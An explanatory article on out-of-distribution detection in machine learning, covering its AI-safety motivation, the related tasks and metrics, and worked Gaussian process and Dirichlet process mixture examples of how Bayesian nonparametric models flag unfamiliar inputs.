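# Recognising inputs unlike the training data, and whether Bayesian nonparametric models solve the problem

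## What it means for an input to be unlike the training data, and why AI safety cares

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning system is unlike the data the system learned from. It is needed because these systems return an answer for every input of the right format, and their confidence can stay high even when the answer is worthless. One long-standing proposal is to use Bayesian models flexible enough that their error bars widen wherever data are missing. Researchers disagree about whether the wider error bars carry information about the world or only reflect an assumption the modeller made at the start.

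*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda for the field, describes speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and performed very poorly on noisy ones, yet were often highly confident in their wrong output. Some of the team had encountered this while training recognisers themselves. In such cases the system does not crash or show an error message, so the user receives a wrong transcript with a high confidence score.

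The same paper gives the problem its standard form. The training data come from a distribution p0, and the model meets a distribution p\* once it is in use. Developers have plenty of labelled examples from p0 but few or none from p\*. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on p\* and that "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. OOD detection is needed only for inputs the model handles badly, so a recogniser that copes with traffic noise does not need to flag it.

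Most machine learning has a much weaker guarantee, that a system will perform well if p0 and p\* are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true. A common weaker assumption is covariate shift: the inputs change, but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, so that p0(y|x) = p\*(y|x). Developers can then reweight each training example by p\*(x)/p0(x). If street noise is ten times as common in use as in training, each street-noise clip counts ten times. The weights become very large where p0(x) is tiny, and outside the support of p0 (the region of input space where the training distribution can produce data) there are no training examples to reweight. Checking the assumption would also require correct answers from p\*, which the developers lack. Amodei and colleagues single this out as a safety problem, since a false assumption that nobody can test leads to silent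 failures.

### Why safety researchers took it up

Many safety mechanisms are themselves learned models. For example, a robot may move only after its vision system classifies the route as clear. If the scene differs enough from the training scenes, that check can fail at the same time as the rest of the system. A second layer of protection therefore adds less than it seems to if it fails on the same inputs as the first.

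A system that acts on its mistakes can also do harm before anyone notices them, whereas a wrong transcript has no effect until somebody reads it. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap, and a controller that overloads the power grid because it is confident, but wrong, that some region has a shortage.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats the detection of unfamiliar inputs as part of monitoring. It compares the people who will operate future AI systems to the crews of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, who need warning of anything unusual but start to ignore alarms that go off too often. The paper adds that detecting unfamiliar inputs also helps catch deliberate misuse, because people who want to misuse a system have an incentive to try new methods, which are harder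 to catch than familiar ones.

Better models still have this problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reproduces a test in which experimenters blurred a photograph more and more and asked a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, where it was taken. Claude's answer changed from the correct bridge in Kyoto to Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence varied between 60% and 90% and gave no usable sign of when the answer had become wrong.

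### Kinds of shift, and the tasks named after them

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs, a few of them blurry. It then receives three inputs: a photograph of an airplane, a cartoon of a cat, and a photograph of a cat that is so blurry the animal could be a small dog.

The airplane is a case of semantic shift, meaning that it comes from a class the model was never trained on. No answer open to the classifier is right. The cartoon cat is covariate shift, since it looks unlike the training photographs and "cat" is still correct. The blurred cat is in-distribution, because the training set had blurry photographs too, and it is simply ambiguous. (Had all the training photographs been sharp, it would be covariate shift as well.)

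A standard classifier has no good way to indicate that an input is unlike its training data. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a zip-code reader that meets a bug splattered across the page and must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits. The softmax function, which divides the probability, is exponential. If the raw score for "cat" exceeds the raw score for "dog" by 5, a cat-or-dog classifier reports a 99.3% probability of cat, and a few cat-like edges in a picture of an airplane are enough to produce a gap of that size. Developers can't solve this simply by adding a "none of the above" class, because they have no data that represent everything else in the world.

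Several research communities work on this problem under overlapping names. The table follows the scheme in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and adds selective classification, using the description in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Task | Airplane | Cartoon cat | Blurred cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection (changes in appearance only) | does not arise | flag | accept |
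| Novelty detection (new classes; no need to sort the old ones) | flag | accept | accept |
| Open-set recognition (new classes, and sort the old ones) | flag | label "cat" | label as best it can |
| OOD detection, mainstream version | flag | label "cat" | label as best it can |
| OOD detection, strict version for high-risk uses | flag | flag | label as best it can |
| Selective classification (the right to abstain on familiar data) | does not arise | does not arise | abstain |

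Outlier detection differs slightly from these because it works on an existing dataset. For example, it would find an airplane picture in a folder of cat pictures before anyone trained a model on the folder.

The distinctions between these tasks are not very firm. Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem with different benchmarks, whereas Lu and colleagues limit open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that models trained on images and text together have blurred the distinctions further, and that the demanding tasks are now OOD detection and anomaly detection.

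None of the tasks in the table covers the case where the input stays the same but the right answer changes. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a patient with a cough in 2020 had the same symptoms as one in 2018, but the likely diagnosis was different. Inspecting the input cannot reveal this kind of change.

### Why there is no agreed definition

It is hard to tell whether an input was "drawn from a different distribution", because a detector usually sees one input at a time, with no label for its distribution. If the supports of two distributions overlap, an input in the overlap could have come from either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) starts from a formalisation with two distributions, one familiar and one new, and notes that perfect detection is then impossible in general.

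Defining an OOD input as one with low probability density under p0 doesn't work either, at least not without further choices. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that density depends on the coordinates. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one can change the ranking of images from most to least probable, although the images are the same. The ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x) doesn't depend on the coordinates, but computing it requires a distribution for "everything else", so one must still specify what OOD inputs are like.

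Inputs can also differ from the training data by degrees. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a standard ten-class dataset in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images became OOD, since the network still classified most of them correctly after the first. Guérin and colleagues also cite work showing that, in spaces as high-dimensional as those of images, even ordinary test images fall outside the region spanned by the training images. They conclude that, strictly speaking, only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution.

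So people define the term to suit the job. *TSRE* (2025) treats detection as a hypothesis test on a single sample. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares inputs with the operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers have claimed that a system is safe. Yang and colleagues let the application determine what "distribution" means, and mention one definition in which OOD inputs are those to which the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise. Guérin and colleagues would drop the concept for safety purposes and detect the model's errors instead. Their proposal is attractive because "wrong answer" has a clear meaning wherever there are labels. It also means that a good detector should accept the cartoon cat if the classifier labels it correctly.

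### A short history

Statisticians first met the problem as one of bad measurements. In 1887 Francis Edgeworth published an article on discordant observations, one of many attempts at a rule for throwing out doubtful data. Pattern recognition later added the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer, and open-set recognition dropped the assumption that every test input belongs to a known class. The current field dates from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, posted in 2016 and published in 2017), which proposed a simple score, the largest probability in the softmax output, and treated low values as suspicious. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi and colleagues, 2021) credits that paper with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and with the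 practice of using one public dataset as familiar and another as foreign. By mid-2017, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, had cut the share of foreign images accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, while still accepting 95% of the familiar ones.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

Most detectors give each input a strangeness score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing the threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 does fix the threshold, at the point where the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and gives the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as familiar. (Here "positive" means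 "familiar", hence the odd name "false positive rate" for missed strangers.)

Suppose a detector gives twenty familiar photographs the whole-number scores from 1 to 20, and four foreign ones scores of 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Of the 80 pairs of one foreign and one familiar photograph, the foreign one scores higher in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 70, so AUROC is 70/80, or 0.875. To accept 95% of the familiar photographs, the threshold has to be just above 19, and two of the four foreign ones fall below it. FPR@95 is therefore 50%, even though the AUROC looks quite good.

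Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, then out of 10,000 inputs this detector catches about five of the ten OOD ones and raises about 500 false alarms on the rest. False alarms on this scale lead to the alarm fatigue that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about.

Published results show the same gap between ranking and reliability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned an average confidence of 91%. That confidence was useless as a probability, but it separated noise from real digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the digits scored even higher. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on digits, tested it on pictures of clothing and got an AUROC of 0.97, although some garments still received very low uncertainty. Results are much worse on harder benchmarks. Across 14 image models, Li and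 colleagues found an average FPR@95 of over 60% for scores based on the classifier's output.

### Bayes' rule, and two kinds of uncertainty

The Bayesian approach looks for the warning in disagreement among hypotheses. A modeller begins with a family of hypotheses and gives each a probability, the prior. After the data D arrive, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / p(D)

Each hypothesis gains or loses according to how probable it made the data that turned up.

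In a simple version of the cats and dogs example, there are only two hypotheses. The ears rule is that pointed ears mean cat, and the snout rule is that a short snout means cat. The modeller finds the ears rule more plausible and gives it a prior of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for the snout rule. In the training photographs, every cat has pointed ears and a short snout, and every dog has neither. Both rules fit perfectly, so p(D | h) is the same for both, and the posterior stays at 0.7 and 0.3 however many such photographs there are.

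For a new input x, a Bayesian averages over the hypotheses instead of choosing one. The result is the posterior predictive distribution (with an integral in place of the sum when hypotheses form a continuum):

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

The airplane's tail fins register as pointed ears and its nose as a long snout, so the ears rule gives "cat", the snout rule gives "dog", and the prediction is 70% cat. In the blurred photograph, neither ears nor snout can be made out, so both rules return 50% and their average is also 50%.

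Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, separates these two cases:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E[H[p(y | x, h)]] + I(y; h | x, D)

The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual hypotheses. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity and would remain even if we knew the true model. The last term is the mutual information between answer and hypothesis. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is correct, and it is large when hypotheses that fit the data disagree about x. The blurred cat has 1 bit of total uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, and the airplane has 0.88 bits, all of it epistemic. A detector that used total uncertainty would therefore rank the blurred cat as stranger than the airplane. Using only the epistemic part would correct this ranking, which is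 much of the appeal of splitting the total.

With neural networks, people often approximate the average by training several networks, then subtract the mean entropy of the networks' individual predictions from the entropy of their mean prediction. Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the split for Bayesian neural networks, though the ideas behind it are decades older and surveys differ about whom to credit. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each to mean several distinct quantities. They also show that the mutual-information term only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be bad.

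The toy example has a more basic weakness. A warning appears only if the family contains hypotheses that disagree about the new input and the posterior still gives them weight. If the airplane had a blunt nose that registered as a short snout, both rules would return "cat", epistemic uncertainty would be zero, and the model would fail without warning, as the speech recogniser did. Both rules also return "cat" for the cartoon cat, with its big ears and tiny snout, and epistemic uncertainty is again zero, but there the answer is correct.

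### Parametric and nonparametric models

A parametric model has a fixed number of adjustable quantities, however much data arrive. A straight line has two, its slope and intercept. If we fit a line to a million noisy points with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, its standard error at input 10 is about a thirtieth of the noise in a single observation, although no data point lies within nine units. If the true curve bends at 2, the prediction at 10 will be wrong despite its small standard error, and more data between 0 and 1 will only shrink that standard error further. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no hypothesis in its family matches the process that produced the data. The risk of misspecification is a reason to want a large family of hypotheses.

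A Bayesian nonparametric model has infinitely many potential parameters, and its complexity can grow with the data. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a function called the kernel sets the covariance between the values at any two inputs. A Dirichlet process mixture is a clustering model that always leaves some probability that the next input belongs to a new cluster. Both seem suited to recognising inputs unlike the training data, since a Gaussian process allows for functions that vary where there is no training data, and a Dirichlet process mixture can put the airplane in a new cluster.

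Amodei and colleagues considered very expressive model families as a remedy for misspecification but thought some of the problem would remain. Even if the family contains every possible computer program, a finite dataset can only support learning among programs up to a certain length, and describing nature may require a longer one.

### Where the disagreement lies

Writing for students, Valdenegro-Toro takes the optimistic view that model uncertainty should be the "premier method" for OOD detection, because it measures how much the model knows about the specific prediction. On this view, the posterior should flag strange inputs, and Bayesian neural networks miss them because their approximations to the posterior are crude. Rudner and Toner give this view some support, writing that exact Bayesian inference represents a model's predictive uncertainty accurately, but that the approximation large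 networks require removes this guarantee. A Gaussian process on a modest dataset needs no such approximation.

Sceptics reply that even an accurate account of the model's uncertainty only describes the model. The prediction for the airplane was 70% because the modeller chose 0.7, and the ten million photographs didn't change it. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general point that predictive beliefs reflect assumptions and design decisions, and aren't guaranteed to match reality. If so, the posterior is the same as the prior where there is no data, and a nonparametric prior is still an assumption, though a richer one.

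A third group would detect novelty directly rather than through uncertainty about labels, by measuring how far an input lies from the training data or how probable it is under a model of the inputs. Li and colleagues give an argument for this change, though they are about as critical of density models. They argue that with unlimited training data, the posterior settles on one hypothesis and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs, such as airplanes, can still appear. It is less clear that this argument applies to a Gaussian process, because under many kernels, functions that fit the training data can still differ far from it.

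Some researchers give little weight to any score that lacks a guaranteed error rate. Amodei and colleagues wanted "statistical assurances" about how often failures would happen, which a strangeness score of 25 doesn't provide. Conformal prediction does provide them. It gives each prediction a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth, provided that the data in use come from the same process as the training data. Rudner and Toner observe that this condition fails in the applications where people most want such a guarantee.

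## Gaussian processes and the case that their uncertainty grows away from the data

The straight line in the last section had a tiny standard error nine units from its nearest data point, because a straight line cannot bend in between. Supporters of Gaussian processes want to fix this misleadingly small error by using a richer family of functions. If the prior allows functions to bend anywhere, functions that match on the training data will still differ far away from it. The error bars then widen without anyone specifying what an unfamiliar input looks like.

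### The argument from flexibility

Ghahramani (2013), in *Bayesian non-parametrics and the probabilistic approach to modelling*, describes a model as a channel that carries information from past data to future predictions. The fixed parameters of a parametric model are a bottleneck in that channel. A nonparametric model has no such bottleneck, and Ghahramani expects flexible models to give "more reasonable forecasts than simpler models". The summary of Ghahramani's talk *Modern Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2013) adds that nonparametric models "by providing good coverage can guard against model inadequacy". (Coverage here means that the prior puts some probability near every possibility. It has nothing to do with how often an interval contains the truth.)

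Ghahramani argues that such a flexible model need not fit noise, because a Bayesian never picks a single best-fitting function. He adds that a complex model has to spread its probability over many possible datasets, so it gives less to any one dataset that a simple model could also have produced.

A Gaussian process still depends on assumptions. As Ghahramani puts it, "All models make assumptions; without assumptions, it is impossible to make any forecasts". The claimed advantage of the Bayesian approach is that its assumptions are explicit, so other people can contest them. For a Gaussian process, the hope is that a fairly mild assumption, that the function is smooth over some distance, will be enough to produce sensible warnings about inputs far from the data.

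### From the prior to the posterior

The derivation is short. The notation here follows Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, the second chapter of the standard textbook on Gaussian processes. Each observation is y = f(x) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σₙ². The prior for f has mean zero, and its covariance comes from a kernel. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

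k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² sets how far the function tends to stray from zero. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far apart two inputs must be before their function values can differ much. Function values are almost equal at inputs much closer together than ℓ, and almost independent at inputs several length scales apart.

One way to picture the posterior is to draw a huge number of functions from the prior and throw away those that disagree with the data. Nobody computes it that way, because Gaussian algebra gives the same answer directly. Suppose there is one observation y at input x₁, and let f\* be the unknown function value at a new input x\*. Under the prior, y and f\* are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and

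Var(y) = k(x₁, x₁) + σₙ²

Cov(f\*, y) = k(x\*, x₁)

Var(f\*) = k(x\*, x\*)

Now write f\* = ay + r, with a = Cov(f\*, y) / Var(y). This choice of a makes the covariance between r and y zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. Learning y therefore settles the part ay and leaves r exactly as uncertain as it was. The posterior mean of f\* is ay and its posterior variance is Var(r):

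mean = k(x\*, x₁) y / (k(x₁, x₁) + σₙ²)

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σₙ²)

For n observations the same argument works with vectors. Let **k**\* hold the covariances between f\* and the function values at the n training inputs, and let K hold the covariances among those n values:

mean = **k**\*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **y**

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**\*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **k**\*

The posterior variance of f at x\* is the prior variance, k(x\*, x\*), minus a non-negative amount that depends on the data. If x\* is far from every training input, **k**\* is close to zero, so this amount is also close to zero and the variance stays near its prior value. The posterior variance represents epistemic uncertainty about f. The variance of a new noisy measurement also includes σₙ², the aleatoric part, which is the same everywhere in this model.

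Both formulas are exact, with none of the approximation that large networks need, and this is a large part of their appeal.

### One observation, worked by hand

Set the signal variance and the length scale to 1 and the noise variance to 0.01, and suppose the only observation is at x = 0. Then k(x, 0)² = exp(−x²), and the formula reduces to

variance at x = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01

At x = 0 the variance is 1 − 1/1.01 = 0.0099, so the standard deviation is 0.10, about the size of the noise. At x = 1 the variance is 1 − 0.368/1.01 = 0.636, and the standard deviation is 0.80. At x = 3, exp(−9) is about 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 1.00, the same as with no data.

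| Input x | Posterior mean, if y = 1 | Standard deviation, Gaussian process | Standard deviation, single-bump model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

More data in the same region would barely change this Gaussian process's uncertainty far from that region. With the million points between 0 and 1 from the straight-line example, its standard deviation at input 10 is still 1.00. The straight line's standard error there, with the same noise, is about 0.003.

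The last column of the table shows a model with one adjustable weight, f(x) = w exp(−x²/2), where w has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Its posterior mean is identical to the Gaussian process's at every input, so comparing those predictions alone cannot distinguish the two models. However, its error bars shrink as x moves away from the data. At x = 3, every function in this family is nearly zero, so the functions barely differ from one another.

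The relevance vector machine, a published Bayesian method, builds its predictions from a small number of bump-shaped basis functions centred on training points. *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, 2005) reports that it is "more certain about its predictions the further one moves away from the data". Their repair adds one extra bump, centred on the new input, for each prediction. Adding infinitely many bumps, everywhere in the input space, gives exactly a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. So on their account, the sensible error bars come from having infinitely many basis functions, and being Bayesian isn't enough to produce them.

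They also ran the three models on two tabular datasets. On Boston house prices, with 13 input variables and about 455 training cases, the average negative log probability of the test outcomes (lower is better) was 0.469 for the original method, 0.408 for the repaired one and 0.219 for the Gaussian process. The order was the same on a simulated robot arm with 2,000 training cases. The Gaussian process also had a lower squared error on both, so some of its advantage came from better predictions rather than from the error bars. Because the test cases came from the same pool as the training cases, these results are evidence about familiar inputs, and the claim about distant ones depends on the algebra.

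### Why the variance acts like a novelty detector

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, rewrite the posterior variance as

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − Σ βᵢ k(x\*, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ depend on x\* and on the training inputs. With a squared-exponential kernel k(x\*, x\*) is the same constant everywhere. What comes off it is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training point.

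That looks much like kernel density estimation, a standard method that estimates p(x), the density of the inputs, by placing a small bump on every data point and adding the bumps up. D'Angelo and Henning describe the epistemic uncertainty, "loosely speaking", as a constant minus p(x). Under this reading, a Gaussian process trained only to predict outputs has also learned the distribution of its inputs. Thresholding its variance would then be a form of density-based OOD detection.

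The likeness is closest when the training points lie several length scales apart. In the example's units, each point then subtracts its own bump, exp(−(x\* − xᵢ)²)/1.01, from the variance, and the sum of the bumps is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. When points lie close together, the two differ. With a hundred observations at 0 and one at 10, a density estimate is a hundred times as high near 0 as near 10, but the Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 0.795 one unit from 0 and 0.797 one unit from 10.

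So with little noise, the variance depends mostly on whether there are any training data nearby, and hardly on how many. This may well be better for novelty detection, since a rare input that occurred in training isn't new. But it also means that one stray airplane image in a training set of cats and dogs would make the region around it look familiar.

(The weights can also be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state otherwise. With training points at 0 and 1 and a new input at 3, the weight on the point at 0 is about −0.11, because the nearer point already carries most of what it could contribute. The total subtracted is still positive.)

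The connection suggests a way to check a detector without choosing a set of foreign inputs. D'Angelo and Henning propose drawing random inputs from regions where the model's uncertainty is low and seeing whether they resemble the training data. If they don't, low uncertainty is a poor sign that an input is like the training data.

### How the observed outputs affect the error bars

Rasmussen and Williams point out that the variance depends only on the inputs, a property of Gaussian distributions, so **y** does not appear in the variance formula. In the worked example, the standard deviations are the same whether the observation at 0 is 1 or 5, even though 5 is about five prior standard deviations from the mean and should cast some doubt on the prior.

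This is attractive for novelty detection because the variance is available before anybody labels the new input, and it depends on where the input lies. For the same reason, it misses cases like the cough in 2020.

Outputs do get in by another route. People rarely know the signal variance, length scale and noise in advance, so they usually pick the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole gives to the observed outputs:

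log p(**y** | X) = −½ **y**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**y** − ½ log |K + σₙ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The term containing **y** improves when the model allows for the outputs that occurred, and the determinant term penalises a model that allows for too wide a range of outputs. With a single observation and everything except s² fixed, the best value is s² = y² − 0.01. An observation of 5 then gives a standard deviation of 5.0 far from the data, and an observation of 0.5 gives 0.49. The width of the error bars far from the data therefore depends on how much the observed outputs varied.

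With enough data this fitting can work well. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a Gaussian process with length scale 1 and noise 0.1, then tried length scales of 0.3 and 3, refitting the other settings each time. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values. With a length scale of 3, the model could explain the data only by raising the noise to 0.89, which treats most of the real variation as random.

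### Where people rely on it

Geologists used Gaussian processes before machine-learning researchers did. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of Robert Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, traces the method's other name, "kriging", to geostatistics and a 1963 work by Matheron. The method suits estimating ore between boreholes, because rock a metre from a borehole is usually similar to the rock sampled there, but rock ten kilometres away may not be.

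Bayesian optimisation uses the error bars to choose what to try next. Suppose an engineer wants the best setting for a process, and each trial is expensive. One common rule is to try the input where the posterior mean plus two standard deviations is highest. In the worked example with y = 1, that sum is 1.19 at x = 0 and 2.01 at x = 3, and it peaks at 2.23 near x = 1.3. The next trial goes there because the input is near a good result but still far enough away to be informative. Broderick (2026) still teaches Bayesian optimisation as a main use of Gaussian processes, in a tutorial that also covers what can go wrong.

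The simplest form of active learning ignores the predicted mean and measures wherever the variance is largest. On the interval from 0 to 3, if the first measurement is at 0, the second is at 3 and the third is at 1.5. Because the variance doesn't depend on the measured outputs, a scientist who has fixed the kernel can plan the whole series before taking any measurements.

Both uses are forgiving in a way that OOD detection isn't. If the error bars are too wide at some input, the engineer wastes one trial there, and the result then replaces the guess. A deployed classifier that accepts a strange input usually gets no such correction. (Some versions of Bayesian optimisation must also avoid dangerous trials, and for them the accuracy of the error bars matters a great deal more.)

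Gaussian processes also predict well on moderately sized tables of numbers. Rasmussen and Williams report a test on a real robot arm with seven joints, predicting the torque at one joint from 21 positions, velocities and accelerations, with 44,484 training cases and 4,449 test cases. As a fraction of the variance in the torques, the squared error was 0.011 for the Gaussian process, 0.040 for a competing nonlinear method, 0.075 for linear regression and 0.104 for a physics-based model. The Gaussian process result used an approximation built on 4,096 of the training cases, because the exact calculation required too much computation. That computation grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so the exact formulas are best suited to small datasets.

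### A test with known answers

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) measured what happens far from the data, which none of those results does. They built two-class problems in two dimensions for which they knew the true class probability at every point. The classes differed only in how far their points tended to lie from the origin. Most of the data lay within a radius of about 30 in one dataset and 20 in the other. They trained a Gaussian process, a Dirichlet process mixture and four methods based on neural networks on 250 to 10,000 points, then tested them on two rings of unfamiliar inputs, at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000.

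(For classification, a Gaussian process models a raw score, and a squashing function turns the score into a probability. The exact formulas no longer apply, but far from the data the score still returns to a mean of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.)

The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 with high uncertainty on both rings at every training size, while the networks mostly gave probabilities near 1 with uncertainty near 0. Grefsrud and colleagues tried many network sizes and training settings, but the networks that gave less confident predictions generally predicted worse on familiar data.

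The Gaussian process clearly did better here, though the result was partly predictable. With 10,000 training points, its fitted length scale on the first dataset was about 7, so the nearer ring began about seven length scales beyond the bulk of the data. At that distance, the formula almost guarantees this result. An input one or two length scales away would have been a harder test.

The Gaussian process's caution did not always make it more accurate. In the outer tail of the second dataset, the networks' confident extrapolation almost matched the true class frequencies, while the Gaussian process's predictions were too close to 0.5. Those predictions were defensible because there was little evidence in that region, but a user who cared only about accuracy would have preferred the networks.

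The fitted settings caused more trouble. On the first dataset, the fitted output scale of the Gaussian process fell from 1.97 with 250 training points to 1.09 with 10,000. Its uncertainty on the distant rings also fell, although no data had been added there. Grefsrud and colleagues then made a third dataset in which the two classes were statistically identical. The true probability was 0.5 everywhere, so the best-fitting function was flat, and the fitted signal variance fell quickly towards zero as data accumulated. The uncertainty became nearly zero at every input, even far from the data, because a Gaussian process can only return to its prior variance there, and the fitting had almost eliminated that variance.

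### What the view needs

The argument works if closeness under the kernel matches the similarity that matters for the task. Even for a table of numbers, this takes some care. If one column is age in years and another is income in dollars, an income difference of 100 outweighs an age difference of 50, so a single length scale makes no sense. The usual solution is to fit a separate length scale for each input variable by marginal likelihood, as Rasmussen and Williams did for the robot arm's 21 inputs.

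That repair can cause novelty detection to miss some unusual inputs. A variable that made no difference to the outputs in training tends to get a very long length scale, so a new input can be extreme in that variable without raising the predictive variance. If the variable never changed in training, the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on its length scale, so fitting leaves the length scale at the modeller's starting value.

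The distance between inputs also has to reflect how different they are, and for images the distance between pixel values often doesn't. D'Angelo and Henning ran exact Gaussian processes on handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, with 1,000 training images per task. Squared-exponential and similar kernels gave the best accuracy but were no better than other kernels at detecting foreign images. With a short length scale, genuine test digits fell outside the region of low uncertainty, and with a long one foreign images fell inside it. No length scale avoided both errors, because some foreign images were closer in pixel values to the training digits than some genuine test digits were. They suggest that a measure of distance suited to images might solve the problem, but the Gaussian process doesn't provide one.

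## Dirichlet process mixtures and the probability of a new category

A Gaussian process does not model categories, so its only sign of an unfamiliar input is wide error bars on some output. A Dirichlet process mixture gives the probability that a new item belongs to a cluster with no members yet. A monitoring system could use this probability directly, and computing it requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs. But the probability depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions about new clusters.

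### The rule for the next item

Suppose n items already belong to K clusters, with N_k of them in cluster k. A new item arrives with features x, and the model gives a weight to each place it could go:

weight of existing cluster k = N_k p(x | cluster k)

weight of a new cluster = α p(x)

Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. The term p(x | cluster k) is the density at x predicted from the items already in cluster k. The term p(x) is the prior predictive density, which averages over every cluster the prior allows and so describes a cluster with no data. The concentration parameter α is positive and acts like a count of imaginary items already in the new cluster.

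In the simplest Gaussian version, items vary around their cluster's centre with a known variance σ², and the prior draws the centres from a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance τ². Write N(x; m, v) for the Gaussian density with mean m and variance v, and x̄_k for the average of the items in cluster k. Then

p(x) = N(x; μ₀, τ² + σ²)

p(x | cluster k) = N(x; m_k, v_k + σ²)

where v_k = 1 / (1/τ² + N_k/σ²) and m_k = v_k (μ₀/τ² + N_k x̄_k/σ²) are the posterior variance and mean of the cluster's centre.

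### A worked example

Suppose there are two clusters of 50 points each, with averages 0 and 10. The variance within each cluster is 1, and cluster centres have a Gaussian prior with mean 5 and variance 25. A new point arrives at x = 13, three units above the second cluster's average.

For that cluster, v_k is 0.02 and m_k is 9.996, so the density at 13 is 0.00474 and the weight is 50 × 0.00474 = 0.237. The other cluster is 13 standard deviations away and adds almost nothing. The prior predictive density at 13 is 0.0229. With α = 1, the probability of a new cluster is 0.0229 / (0.0229 + 0.237), or 8.8%. With α = 10, the probability is 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.237), or 49%.

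| Input x | New cluster, α = 1 | New cluster, α = 10 | Relative Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | −25.0 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.1% | 10% | −2.1 |
| 13 | 8.8% | 49% | −6.5 |
| 14 | 68% | 96% | −12.9 |

The last column belongs to a simpler method, explained below. The point at 5 is the average of all the data, yet the model is almost certain that it is new, because it is five standard deviations from either cluster.

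Raising α from 1 to 10 multiplies the odds of a new cluster by ten at every x, so the inputs keep the same order from least to most novel. Changing α therefore has the same effect as moving an alarm threshold. If the alarm goes off when the probability of a new cluster reaches 50%, inputs to the right of the second cluster trigger it from about 13.8 when α = 1 and from about 13.0 when α = 10. The positions of the 100 points don't determine which value of α is better, since that depends on how common new clusters are and how much harm a false alarm does.

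The probability of a new cluster also depends on the prior on the centres. A modeller with no idea where new clusters might appear could raise its standard deviation from 5 to 50. This spreads p(x) more thinly, so with α = 1 the probability that an input at 13 belongs to a new cluster falls from 8.8% to 3.2%. With a vaguer prior, the model therefore flags fewer inputs near the known clusters as new. The effect compounds with the number of features, because the density thins out along each of them.

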